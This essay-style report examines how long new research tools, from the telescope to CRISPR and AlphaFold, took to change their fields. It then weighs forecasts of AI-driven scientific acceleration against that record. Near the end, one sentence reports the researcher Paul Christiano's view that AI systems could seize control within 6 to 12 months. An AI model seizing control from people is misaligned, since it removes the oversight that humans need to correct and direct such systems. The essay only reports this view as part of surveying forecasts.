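| X-ray crystallography, 1912 | 1 year | – | about 80 years | – | phases, then growing crystals |
| Computer weather forecasts, 1950 | – | 5 years | 8 years | 8 years | starting maps, choice of model |
| DNA sequencing, 1977 | 5 years | – | 33 years | – | tests that predict results in patients |
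| PCR, 1983 | – | 8 years | – | – | a heat-resistant enzyme |
| Cryo-EM, 1984 | 29 years | 41 years | about 30 years | – | cameras |
| CRISPR-Cas9, 2012 | 18 months | 4 years | – | 11 years | delivery into organs, trials |
| Weather models trained on past data, about 2018 | – | – | 4 years | 7 years | observations |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 19 months | 3 years | none visible | none yet | experiments and drug trials |
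| Language models in laboratories, 2022 | none agreed | months | unclear | none yet | experiments and checking |
| AI in mathematics, 2025 | 10 months | – | 15 months | – | people's understanding of the proofs |
| AI agents in AI research, no agreed start | – | – | since late 2025 | – | computing for experiments |

The threshold for wide use is a thousand papers a year for PCR and CRISPR, and half of all new structures for cryo-EM.

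Tools from 1608, 1912, 2012, 2020 and 2025 led to a major finding within two years, while tools from about 1625 and 1984 took decades. Lags have not shortened steadily over the four centuries. Raising a field's output usually took much longer than producing a major finding, and the tools that did so within ten years were all used for weather, mathematics or AI itself.

### What separates short lags from long ones

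Lags tend to be short when results are quick and easy to check. Anyone with a good enough telescope could look for Jupiter's moons on the next clear night. Forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right, and volunteers checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. By contrast, drug companies need years of trials to learn whether a medicine works.

The first CRISPR medicine took 11 years, even though a laboratory can sequence a cell's DNA and soon see whether an edit was made. Sequencing doesn't show whether the edit helps a patient, which is much harder to verify. Similarly, the Royal Society took about a year to confirm that Leeuwenhoek's tiny animals existed, but doctors took two more centuries to find a way of testing whether such creatures cause disease. An easy check therefore shortens the lag only to milestones that depend on what it checks.

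Much of the time needed to verify a new medicine is spent waiting. The three phases of trials take about eight years, and a faster laboratory doesn't change how long patients take to get better or worse. Some of this time can be cut, though. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, partly because companies overlapped the phases of their trials and began manufacturing before they had results. Verification can also be slow in fields that don't have to wait for biological processes. In mathematics, 29 years passed between the computer proof of the four-colour theorem and a formal proof of it.

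Several long lags ended when a missing method or component became available. Koch needed a way to grow bacteria, crystallographers needed a way to find phases, and cryo-EM needed a better camera. The inventors of PCR already had most of what they needed. Marshall (2025) recounts that in 1976, seven years before Mullis thought of PCR, a team at the University of Cincinnati isolated a DNA polymerase from *Thermus aquaticus* that could build DNA at 80°C. The Cetus team could therefore look for its heat-resistant enzyme in a bacterium others had already studied.

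By 2011 laboratories had TALEN kits and the skills to use them, yet TALENs never spread as quickly as CRISPR, so kits and skills alone don't guarantee rapid adoption.

Price and ease of use explain well why some tools spread faster than others. A new CRISPR guide cost tens of dollars, and using a chatbot takes only a typed question. Cryo-EM, which needs a microscope costing millions, spread more slowly. DNA sequencing fits this pattern less well. Its price fell 190,000-fold, but for the first decade of that fall the drug industry kept getting fewer medicines for its money. Cheaper sequencing made the tool widely available but didn't make the next step in developing a drug any cheaper.

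The cost of building a tool's first version is a poor guide to how long the tool takes to produce results. Of the ten tools that most often led to Nobel-winning discoveries, Krauss found that most cost less than $1,000 to develop, in 2025 prices. X-ray diffraction was one of the cheap ones, and it took 46 years to yield a protein structure. Ernst Ruska's electron microscope cost about $2,800. Its much more expensive successors produced detailed structures of proteins that don't form crystals some 80 years later.

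Large datasets shortened the lag for several AI tools. GraphCast learned from 39 years of weather maps and AlphaFold from the Protein Data Bank. Galileo had no such data and was as quick as either. The human genome is a more telling exception, since biologists had a nearly complete list of genes by 2003 and mostly went on studying the proteins they already knew. The weather maps and protein structures were examples of right answers that a program could learn from, but biologists couldn't tell from a list of genes which ones matter in a disease.

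Researchers' incentives to study well-known proteins help to explain why sequencing the genome had so little effect at first. Weather centres, by contrast, publish scores that anyone can compare, so a centre that ignores a better model soon looks bad. But strong incentives can't do much alone. Drug companies would earn a fortune from a good treatment for Alzheimer's disease, but they have failed for decades to find one. Weak incentives don't always slow adoption, either. Cetus showed little interest in PCR in the method's first year, yet PCR reached ordinary laboratories within a few years.

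These factors mostly act on different milestones. Price and ease of use affect how fast a tool spreads. Complementary inventions often determine when it yields its first major finding. The effort and expense of verification, along with waiting time, have the most influence on field output and products. That is why CRISPR can be among the fastest tools on record to reach laboratories even though its medicines took about as long as usual to reach patients.

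### Revolutions driven by tools

A list of well-known tools can't show whether lags have shortened across science. Several people have made larger counts, usually to argue that new tools drive science more than new ideas do.

Rickard's *An excerpt from a Freeman Dyson talk* reproduces one such count. Dyson, a physicist, counted seven scientific revolutions in 500 years driven by new concepts: quantum mechanics and those associated with Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein and Freud. He counted about twenty that began with a tool. He thought Thomas Kuhn's book on scientific revolutions had misled a generation, because Kuhn took quantum mechanics as his model and so made every revolution look like a change of concepts.

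The count depends on one person's judgement of what a revolution is, and ideas and tools are hard to separate. Galileo's discovery of Jupiter's moons is credited to the telescope, but it mattered so much because Copernicus had already argued that the Earth moves.

The historian Peter Galison made a more detailed case in *Image and Logic* (1997), a history of particle detectors. Some physicists built devices that produced pictures of particle tracks, such as cloud chambers, and others built electronic counters and drew conclusions from statistics. Galison argued that each group kept its own skills and its own idea of good evidence while theories changed. On this view, instruments develop to some extent independently of theory, so a new one may become available long before or long after theorists know what to do with it.

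An observation by the astronomer Martin Harwit suggests that unplanned discoveries can come especially fast. According to Astronomy (2005), he noted that astronomers found quasars, X-ray stars, infrared stars and the cosmic microwave background (faint radiation left over from the early universe) as soon as they had the tools. Most were complete surprises.

Unplanned discoveries are likely to come sooner after a new instrument than planned ones. An unplanned discovery can be anything just beyond the reach of the old instruments, so a better one can reveal it almost immediately, as the telescope did with Jupiter's moons. A planned discovery has a specific target, whose difficulty is already fixed. Astronomers looked for the yearly shift in the apparent positions of nearby stars for two centuries before their instruments could measure it.

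### Krauss's 761 discoveries

Alexander Krauss has collected the largest dataset on tools and discoveries, described in *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024). It covers 761 major discoveries, of which 533 won a Nobel Prize between 1901 and 2022. The other 228 come from seven books that each list the hundred greatest scientists or discoveries across all fields and periods. Krauss used the main publication on each discovery to record the methods and instruments behind it. Statistical methods played a part in 62% of the discoveries, and centrifuges, X-ray diffraction and spectrometers in at least 10% each.

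In *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026), a book that draws on the same data, Krauss reports that the average time from a new tool to the major discovery it led to fell from 30 years in the 1800s to 21 in the first half of the 1900s, 10 in the second half and 6 since then. According to AcademicJobs, a careers website that summarises his research, 51% of discoveries since 1975 came within four years of the tool.

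If a tool has the same chance of producing its discovery every year, the gaps follow an exponential distribution, with many short gaps and a few very long ones. This model puts 49% of gaps under four years if the average is 6 years, and 33% if the average is 10. The actual share, 51%, is a little higher than either, which probably means that the real gaps are even more lopsided, with a large group of discoveries made almost at once.

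Some gaps are short because the discoverers invented the tool themselves, and a scientist who builds an instrument to answer a question normally starts using it straight away. AcademicJobs reports that this happened in 25% of the Nobel-winning discoveries. In 47%, the discoverers used a tool that someone else had made, and these cases are the best evidence of how fast science takes up new tools. In the remaining 28%, the tool was itself the discovery, so there is no gap to measure, and an average that counted these cases as zero would be much too low.

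In a later paper, *Predictable serendipity* (2026), Krauss finds that discoverers reported a lucky moment in about one in six major discoveries. He argues that such luck usually depends on someone using a powerful new tool for the first time, and that other researchers with the same tool could have made the same finding. His argument fits Harwit's list.

### Tools that led nowhere

Every discovery in Krauss's data has a tool behind it, but nobody has listed the tools that never led to a major discovery. *Big and Small* (2010) describes one old example, the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from around 80 BC that calculated the phases of the Moon, the motions of the planets and eclipses. The technology then disappeared for about a thousand years. A study that starts from discoveries would leave out such an instrument rather than count it as a slow tool.

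Suppose researchers introduce 100 new tools. Forty lead to a major discovery, after 10 years on average, and the other 60 never do. A study of discoveries would correctly report an average lag of 10 years for the forty, but it couldn't show how likely a new tool is to lead to a major discovery within 10 years, because it would leave out the other 60. If the forty lags follow an exponential distribution, about 25 of the 100 tools will have led to a major discovery within 10 years.

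The best of the statistical models Krauss ran on the data explained only about a quarter of the variation (an R² of 0.25), though AcademicJobs calls their predictive power strong. Even a better model couldn't show how often tools fail, because the dataset includes no failures.

Krauss defines tools so broadly that the link between tools and discoveries looks tighter than it is. The definition includes mathematics and statistics, as sophisticated methods that extend human thought. Roger Penrose's 1965 proof that black holes can form therefore counts as a discovery made with a method, although he used no observation or experiment. Nearly every scientist since 1900 has used mathematics, statistics or an instrument, so it is not very surprising that every major discovery in that period needed one.

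### Choosing when the tool began

Mathematics also raises the question of when a tool begins. Krauss dates each of his ten leading tools to its first creation, and notes that people have vastly improved all of them since. He dates PCR to 1985, when the first paper appeared, although Mullis saw the first sign of DNA copying in 1983. He dates the spectrometer to 1946, when physicists built the nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) kind, which reads the structure of molecules from the magnetism of their atoms. He chose it over the first spectrograph, from 1859, because it has become far more important. A discovery made with NMR in 1950 would have a gap of 4 years if counted from 1946, or 91 if counted from 1859.

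The length of a lag depends on the starting date chosen. Physicists detected gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, with the LIGO detectors in 2015, and Krauss points out that the discovery came in the same year as the improved detector. But LIGO uses lasers, and Charles Townes built the maser, the laser's forerunner, in 1954. Counting from the maser, the gap is 61 years. The table above has the same weakness. Cryo-EM took 29 years to reach its breakthrough counting from the first viruses in glassy water, but only a year or two counting from the new cameras.

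If gaps are always measured from the latest version of a tool, they can shrink just because upgrades come more often. Suppose an instrument gets a major new version every 60 years and discoveries are spread evenly over time. On average, a discovery then comes 30 years after the latest version. If new versions come every 12 years instead, the average falls to 6 years. The first and last figures in Krauss's series are also 30 and 6 years. His gaps may not have arisen this way, but the averages alone can't rule it out.

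Discoveries that rely on several tools cause a similar problem. If a discovery needed statistics from 1925, an electron microscope from 1933 and a computer program from last year, the program will look like the tool that made it possible. That may well be right, since the other tools had been available for decades. But as scientists use more tools in each study, the newest one is likely to be more recent, which shortens the gap between that tool and the discovery.

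### Why looking back shortens the lag

The number of new tools grows over time, which makes any study that starts from discoveries and looks backward find lags that are too short. To see why, suppose again that each tool has the same chance m of producing its discovery in any given year. The average lag, measured forward from the tool, is then 1/m years. The share of tools with a lag of about L years is proportional to

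e^(−mL)

Suppose also that the number of new tools grows at a rate g a year. Compared with today, the number that appeared L years ago was smaller by the factor

e^(−gL)

Today's discoveries with a lag of L years all come from tools of that age. Their number is proportional to the product of the two expressions, which is

e^(−(m + g)L)

This is the same kind of distribution as before, with m + g in place of m. Someone who looks back from today's discoveries therefore sees an average lag of

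1/(m + g)

With m = 0.05, the true average lag is 20 years. If the number of new tools grows by 4% a year (g = 0.04), the average lag measured backward from today's discoveries is 1/0.09, or about 11 years. The two averages differ even if every lag is measured correctly, because fewer than half as many new tools appeared 20 years ago as appear now. Today's discoveries are therefore more likely to come from young tools.

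Tools have probably multiplied faster than that in recent decades. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, trained a program to identify papers whose main contribution is a new method, and ran it on more than 3 million articles. The share of such papers rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019, accelerating suddenly around 1990, when personal computers became cheap enough for most laboratories. That is growth of 1.8% a year, so if the total number of papers grew by 3% a year, the number of methods papers grew by about 5%. Methods papers are only a rough measure of the number of tools that could lead to major discoveries, but no better count is available.

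However, this bias can't explain Krauss's trend. If the true average lag (m) and the growth rate of new tools (g) stay the same, the backward average does too, so every period would show the same lag. For the gap to fall from 30 years to 6 with no change in m, the number of new tools would now have to be growing by about 13% a year, doubling roughly every five years, even if it wasn't growing at all in the 1800s. The number of methods papers has grown much more slowly.

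Using the formula in reverse gives a rough correction. The growth rates here are guesses, except that 5% follows the estimate for methods papers.

| Period | Average gap in Krauss's data | Assumed growth in new tools | Corrected average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800s | 30 years | 2% a year | 75 years |
| 1900 to 1950 | 21 years | 3% a year | 57 years |
| 1950 to 2000 | 10 years | 5% a year | 20 years |
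| Most recent | 6 years | 5% a year | 9 years |

The corrected lags are all longer and fall more steeply. Growth in the number of tools distorts long lags most, because a tool that takes 75 years to raise scientific output dates from a time when there were very few tools.

Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann ask whether AI will speed up the invention of methods. If it does, g will rise and backward averages will fall again, even if no tool raises scientific output any sooner. With m fixed at 0.05, raising g from 0.04 to 0.15 would reduce the observed average from 11 years to 5.

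Sorting the data by the date of the tool creates a different distortion, because recent tools have not had time to show long lags. The Nobel part of Krauss's list, for example, ends in 2022. If the true average lag is 20 years, the discoveries made by then with tools built in 2010 will have an average lag of only 5.4 years. The table at the start of this section has the same problem, since a tool from 2020 or 2025 can appear there only with a short lag or with "none yet".

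*The Nobel Prize delay* (2014) finds that the time between a discovery and its Nobel Prize has grown in every field, most of all in physics, and that more and more prizes come over 20 years after the work. So the most recent discoveries on a list of prizes are those that the committees recognised unusually quickly. Scientific American quotes the network scientist Santo Fortunato as saying that discoveries with a big impact still win their prizes quickly. The prize for CRISPR came after eight years. Such discoveries may also have followed their tools quickly, and if so, the figure of 6 years comes from a small and unusually fast group.

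### What survives the corrections

It is fairly certain that major discoveries now depend on much newer tools than they did in the 1800s, and the growth in the number of tools doesn't account for this. It is less certain that any particular tool now leads to discoveries sooner, because upgrading tools more often would produce the same figures.

Other evidence suggests that people now take up new possibilities faster. A study of major inventions, quoted by (Roughly) Daily, estimates when the last missing piece existed and each invention became straightforward to make, then measures how long it took to appear. Counting from that date avoids some of the trouble with dating tools. Of the 60 inventions since 1900, 75% appeared within 10 years, and none took more than 50. Thirty of all the inventions studied took more than a century, and 29 of those date from before 1900.

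Like Krauss's, that list omits any invention that nobody has made yet, even one that became possible in 1930. It also stops around 1970, and when an invention became straightforward is a matter of opinion. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* reaches a similar view from examples alone. It treats a wait of many years as normal for recent inventions, several decades for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and centuries before that. Its examples include the 50 years or more between Newcomen's steam engine and Watt's, and the decade or more it took to turn penicillin from a mould into a drug.

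The best way to avoid looking backward is to follow every tool introduced in a certain period forward, including the failures. *Instruments on large optical telescopes* (2016) does something like this for astronomy. It counts the papers from each instrument after astronomers began using it, and finds that the yearly number usually peaks after five to eight years if nobody upgrades the instrument. Output falls after that because users finish the easiest projects first and other observatories build something better. These instruments all belong to one era and one field, so they can't show a trend, and paper counts don't measure major discoveries. Still, the timing of the peak is evidence that modern astronomers get much of a new instrument's value early.

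There is no comparable evidence that the later milestones now come sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites work by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri on how major technologies spread between countries. New technologies now reach other countries sooner after their invention, but the time until most people there use them may have grown. A technology's first arrival in a country resembles a first major finding in that a few well-placed people are enough, while wide use depends on many more.

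The same work estimates how long the benefits of invention take to reach an average person by measuring how many years after a rich country the world as a whole reached the same life expectancy. The average lag is 48 years behind the United States, 46 behind Germany and 50 behind Britain. The lag has shrunk over time, but only from the high forties to the low forties. Part of it is due to poverty rather than the slow spread of inventions. The study's forecasts assume no further shortening and use a lag of 48 years for health and 60 for economic growth.

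## Forecasts of rapid AI-driven progress, judged by the record

Past research tools took anywhere from months to centuries to change their fields, so optimists and sceptics about AI can both cite cases that support their view. Some optimists expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 and to produce a century of progress in biology within a decade. Some sceptics expect a change on the scale of electricity, spread over decades.

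### Three forecasts and their conditions

The best-known forecast for science is in Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. That would include eliminating most cancer, preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, and perhaps doubling the human lifespan.

Amodei's 5 to 10 years start only when "powerful AI" exists. He defines it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that can do anything a person can do from a computer, including directing experiments. It would work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it might arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. Anthropic, his company, has since suggested early 2027. In late 2025, Redwood Research's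 *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. On 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

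The forecasters assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. They also urge companies to pause, and if companies do, a missed date would not count against the forecast.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 was an "internal goal" and that the company might miss it, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the intermediate goal, an automated "research intern".

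### The case for slowness

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan describe AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares it to electricity and the internet. Both had far-reaching effects, but these took decades because people and organisations had to change how they worked.

In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the number of published papers doubles every 12 years while progress appears to be slowing. They argue that companies and funders who want to speed up the production of papers are therefore "adding lanes to a highway" when the delay is at a toll booth. They have also counted more than 600 papers in which scientists misused machine learning, and they fear that AI could make a flawed theory's predictions good enough that scientists keep using it.

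*Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, an Asimov Press essay, gives an example of that last danger. Maxwell's equations implied radio waves before anyone had detected them. A program trained on the electrical measurements of the time might have predicted every measurement correctly without ever leading anyone to radio.

Blekhman, a biologist, expects laboratories to repeat the productivity paradox of the 1980s until their institutions change. He lists delays that AI barely affects: a grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, a mouse colony with the right genes takes many months to breed, and recruiting patients takes years.

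His best example is Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. The company saved most of the time by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby.

Benjamin Jones puts a number on the argument. He asks how many of the research tasks that people now do AI must take over before progress becomes ten times as fast. With the assumptions behind his figure of 2.25 (a third of research spending goes to machines, and progress is a harmonic mean), an infinitely good AI gives a speedup of

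1 / (2ρ/3)²

where ρ is the share of today's human tasks that people still do.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 80% | 56 |
| 90% | 225 |

A tenfold speedup therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however clever it is. Jones applies this to Amodei's forecast, concluding that if more than half of those tasks can't be done on a computer, even millions of cheap geniuses won't bring a tenfold gain. The threshold depends heavily on how strong the bottlenecks are. If they are somewhat weaker (an exponent of −1/2 in his formula instead of −1), taking over about 30% of the tasks would be enough.

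Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to the whole economy, where the tasks that AI can't do act as weak links and may hold back growth for a long time.

Benjamin Jones's model may still overestimate progress in fields such as medicine. It assumes that a laboratory can move its budget to whatever remains slow, but money can't speed up some steps, such as waiting for mice to age. The model could also underestimate progress, because it keeps the list of tasks fixed, while a new method can make a task unnecessary.

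### A tool or a researcher

Amodei accepts most of these limits, but he denies that they make AI similar to earlier tools. He lists the speed of cells and animals, missing data, the unpredictability of complex systems, and laws. He argues that biologists who doubt AI think of it as a way to analyse data, whereas he means a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs robots or people to run them, and invents new methods.

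In the formula for overall speedup, p, the share of the work that gets faster, stays small for a tool that speeds up one particular step. A researcher moves on to whichever step is now slowest, so p can keep growing. A general system could also build complementary inventions like those the light microscope and X-ray crystallography needed before they could raise scientific output.

People who build or study AI disagree about its role in science. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, groups it with the telescope, microscope and computer, and calls it "a tool nonetheless". He leads scientific work at Google DeepMind and has no obvious reason to play AI down. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, argues that AI already takes part in discovery, and that a scientist's role can shrink to setting the goal, prompting the system and supervising it.

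The results of 2026 support both descriptions. OpenAI's model found the unit distance counterexample by itself, while Alpöge supplied the strategy for the Riemann proof. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, far more than a single step but much less than all of it.

Amodei's most detailed argument is about new tools. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a technique such as CRISPR or genome sequencing. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He argues that skill seems to matter more than luck, because a few people make these discoveries, often repeatedly. He adds that many were cheap and that many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor.

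Krauss's data support the point about cost, since most of his leading tools cost little to develop. The CRISPR example is weaker. In 2005, biologists noticed that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and guessed from this what the repeats were for. A cleverer reader might have seen the match sooner, but only once databases held enough virus sequences.

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *A golden age of science is coming* (2026) that two limits on research have disappeared. Countries could train more scientists only by accepting less talented ones, and Smith cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that this has lowered the average ability of American researchers by 37 to 53%. Each scientist also needed decades to reach the frontier of a field. AI agents need only chips and can absorb a field's literature very quickly, so research effort in Bloom's equation could grow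 much faster than any human workforce. Smith expects a golden age over the next few decades, a much slower schedule than Amodei's.

Adding researchers helps only if they have the resources they need. Two fifths of the scientists in Google's survey already had a growing backlog of untested ideas. Even Google DeepMind, which makes such systems, considers validation the biggest question for policymakers and science funders (*Conjecture Machines*, 2026). Kapoor and Narayanan's toll booth describes this problem well.

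AI can also help with some of the checking. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) describes how a coding agent can now reproduce a paper's analysis and try many variations of it, which few reviewers have the patience to do. This works where the data are public and the claim rests on the analysis, but it can't show whether a drug works.

In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen expects slower progress than Amodei does because he considers human failings and institutional and legal constraints more binding. Amodei argues that AI will find ways round many constraints over time, and that doctors and patients usually adopt a medicine quickly once it exists. Some evidence supports Amodei. The US drug regulator has changed its rules so that one trial can cover several rare liver diseases. But it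 did so after a successful treatment, and doctors still need permission for each trial.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress, despite a long history of exaggerated claims about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and people with the best records of forecasting world events underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Events they expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months.

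Todd's results concern AI's own abilities and provide no evidence about how long new medicines take. If Altman's estimate also took up to three times as long as predicted, the automated researcher he described in October 2025 would arrive between March 2028 and early 2033, though nobody has tested this rule over such a long period.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the AI Futures Project's February assessment of its own scenario, found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace. By July the forecasters had raised this to about 75%. Second Thoughts, a blog critical of the scenario, objected that much of the 65% came from benchmark scores and data centres. By the forecasters' own estimate, AI had sped up work by only 17% as much as they had predicted. The forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since risen above their forecast.

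Their dates have moved a great deal within a year:

1. In January 2026, according to the Irish Examiner, they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, instead of 2027.
2. In April Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known member, moved his own date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports.
3. In August, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group shortened its forecasts slightly. Kokotajlo, the most optimistic about speed, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.
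4. In November all of the update's contributors expected one in 2027.

Revising a forecast when new data arrive is reasonable, but a date that moves this much depends on very few measurements, and the next measurement could move it again.

### Mathematics and software

The closest precedent for AI in mathematics is weather forecasting with models trained on past data. Both fields had a large, clean record to learn from and an easy way to score results. Amodei's 2024 definition of powerful AI included proving unsolved theorems, which AI had done by May 2026. This is the clearest evidence so far for any part of his forecast.

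The remaining bottleneck in mathematics is people's understanding of proofs. AI may well remove much of it, because rewriting a proof clearly is also desk work, and a mathematician can quickly tell whether an explanation helps. AI is less likely to decide which questions people should care about.

Progress is slower in software than in mathematics because someone still has to specify the task and notice when a program passes its tests but does the wrong thing. AI can ask questions and write more tests, so this bottleneck should shrink. I expect large gains in both fields by 2028, with software lagging behind mathematics.

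### AI research

Computer chips are the best precedent for a technology that helps to build its own successor. Each generation of chips ran the software that engineers used to design the next one. This offset some of the rising difficulty of improving chips, but chip density still grew at a steady rate instead of accelerating, and only because companies kept adding researchers.

AI might break this pattern because design software took over only some of the engineers' work, while AI could eventually take over nearly all of it. Progress at Anthropic has accelerated. Ifeng's *Former OpenAI Researcher Changes Tune* (2026) reports that the company's score on METR's main measure rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year since then.

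Lifland and colleagues also use METR's estimates to put the speedup from AI alone at 1.7-fold. They stress that this requires much more than a 1.7-fold gain in each employee's productivity. If the production function gives labour and computing equal weight and r is −1, labour has to become 5.7 times as productive to raise output 1.7-fold with the same chips. Even with r near 0, it has to become 2.9 times as productive.

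Their estimates of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive depend on the method:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line projection of AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Projection of the share of Anthropic's work that AI does | late 2027 |
| Projection of how much faster staff say AI makes them | mid-2028 |

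The earliest date deserves the least weight. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speedup this large by November. If METR's method would report such a speedup 80% of the time when it is real, and 20% of the time when the true one is smaller, someone who fully trusted the old model should put the chance that the speedup is real at only about 14% after the report. Lifland and colleagues concluded instead that the model was wrong. Other data, including the automation shares at Anthropic, support their conclusion, but the February date comes from that same model.

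The other projections don't have this problem, but they extend short trends. The last one relies on people's estimates of their own speedup, and such estimates were badly wrong in METR's trial of programmers.

Progress is still limited by computing power for experiments and by judgement about which experiments to run. The *TasteVal* results suggest that AI can ease the computing limit by improving that judgement, but AI can't quickly build more chip factories.

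There is therefore good evidence for further acceleration in 2027. AI could also make the best human researchers unnecessary that year, but I think the evidence is too weak to call this likely. Others disagree in both directions. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress and thinks AI systems could seize control within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and many people remain sceptical.

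### Laboratory science

AlphaFold is the closest precedent for AI's effect on laboratory research. Biologists adopted it immediately, but it had a larger effect on which proteins they studied than on how many structures they produced.

Materials science shows the same gap between prediction and experiment. GNoME, another Google DeepMind system, predicted 380,000 stable new materials, which Kohli equates to about 800 years of scientific progress. He adds that the most promising ones still need to be made and tested. A laboratory that made and tested ten a day would take 104 years to get through them all. Nobody needs to test every one, but "years of progress" means little when it is based on predictions instead of findings. Amodei's forecast is open to the same criticism unless someone specifies which output to count.

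Amodei suggests that AI could run experiments by controlling robots or by telling people what to do. Only robots remove the bottleneck, because a technician directed by AI still takes as long as before to do the bench work. That work would therefore still count as a human task in Benjamin Jones's model.

Laboratory science will probably speed up unevenly, because robots still handle chemistry far better than they handle animals. Large gains are possible in chemistry and materials science within a few years where one laboratory can make and test samples automatically. A tenfold speedup across biology by the early 2030s would require automating work that nobody has yet automated on any scale.

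### Medicine

Medicine has the most discouraging precedents, above all the long fall in new drugs per research dollar while sequencing and screening became vastly cheaper.

Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. Statistics support part of this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial needs roughly

16 / d²

patients in each of two groups, where d is the average benefit divided by the usual variation between patients (its standard deviation). A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, and a strong one with d = 1 needs 16. Regulators cleared the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year. Amodei expects about a year from start to finish for drugs that work very well.

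But even a drug with a strong effect can take years to test. Casgevy's effect was about as strong as an effect can be, and its testing in people still took more than four. Rare harms are also no easier to find when a drug works well. A trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. The vaccine trials were fast partly because the virus was infecting huge numbers of people.

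Whether Amodei's schedule is possible depends on how long trials take. If drugs still spend eight years in trials, a decade leaves time for only one generation of new medicines, so researchers couldn't use its results to design a second. If trials took a year or two, there would be time for several generations.

His forecast also implies far more drug testing. American regulators approve about 46 new drugs a year, so 100 years of progress in 10 would mean about 460 a year if each were as valuable as today's. About 10% of the drugs that enter human trials win approval, so at that rate about 4,600 would have to enter trials every year, and companies would have to find patients for all of them. Better drugs would reduce the number needed, because a cure is worth more than a slight improvement.

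The most promising way for AI to help is to improve the tests that come before human trials. Scannell and Bosley's model of drug screening supports this, and Amodei also hopes for better animal models, cell models and simulations. Researchers could check new models against decades of drugs that have already succeeded or failed in patients, without waiting for new trials. That record is much smaller and messier than the weather archive, and a model that explains old failures may not predict new ones. Even if this works, most of the benefit would come after 2030.

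### What would count by the end of 2028

Some of these disputes involve predictions with dates. The sceptical essay *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" and will not have fully automated AI research. METR's estimate already counts against the first prediction, although "meaningfully" is open to interpretation. The second contradicts the AI Futures Project's forecast.

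| Field | Evidence for rapid progress | Evidence for slower progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and software | textbooks and new human proofs build on the AI proofs of 2026; agents finish week-long software projects without repairs | proofs pile up that nobody can explain; people spend the saved time on repairs |
| AI research | a company stops relying on human researchers; models improve at least three times as fast as before 2025 | the speedup stays near two, or fades when computing grows more slowly |
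| Laboratory science | backlogs of untested hypotheses shrink; yearly counts of tested materials or protein structures jump above their trend | counts stay on trend while predictions multiply |
| Medicine | far more new drugs enter trials; more of them succeed in phase II; trials become much shorter | more candidates, with the same failure rate and the same waits |

If AI models improve faster while companies also buy far more chips, outsiders won't be able to tell how much of the gain came from using AI in the research. Progress during a period when a company's computing for experiments stays flat would be much more informative.

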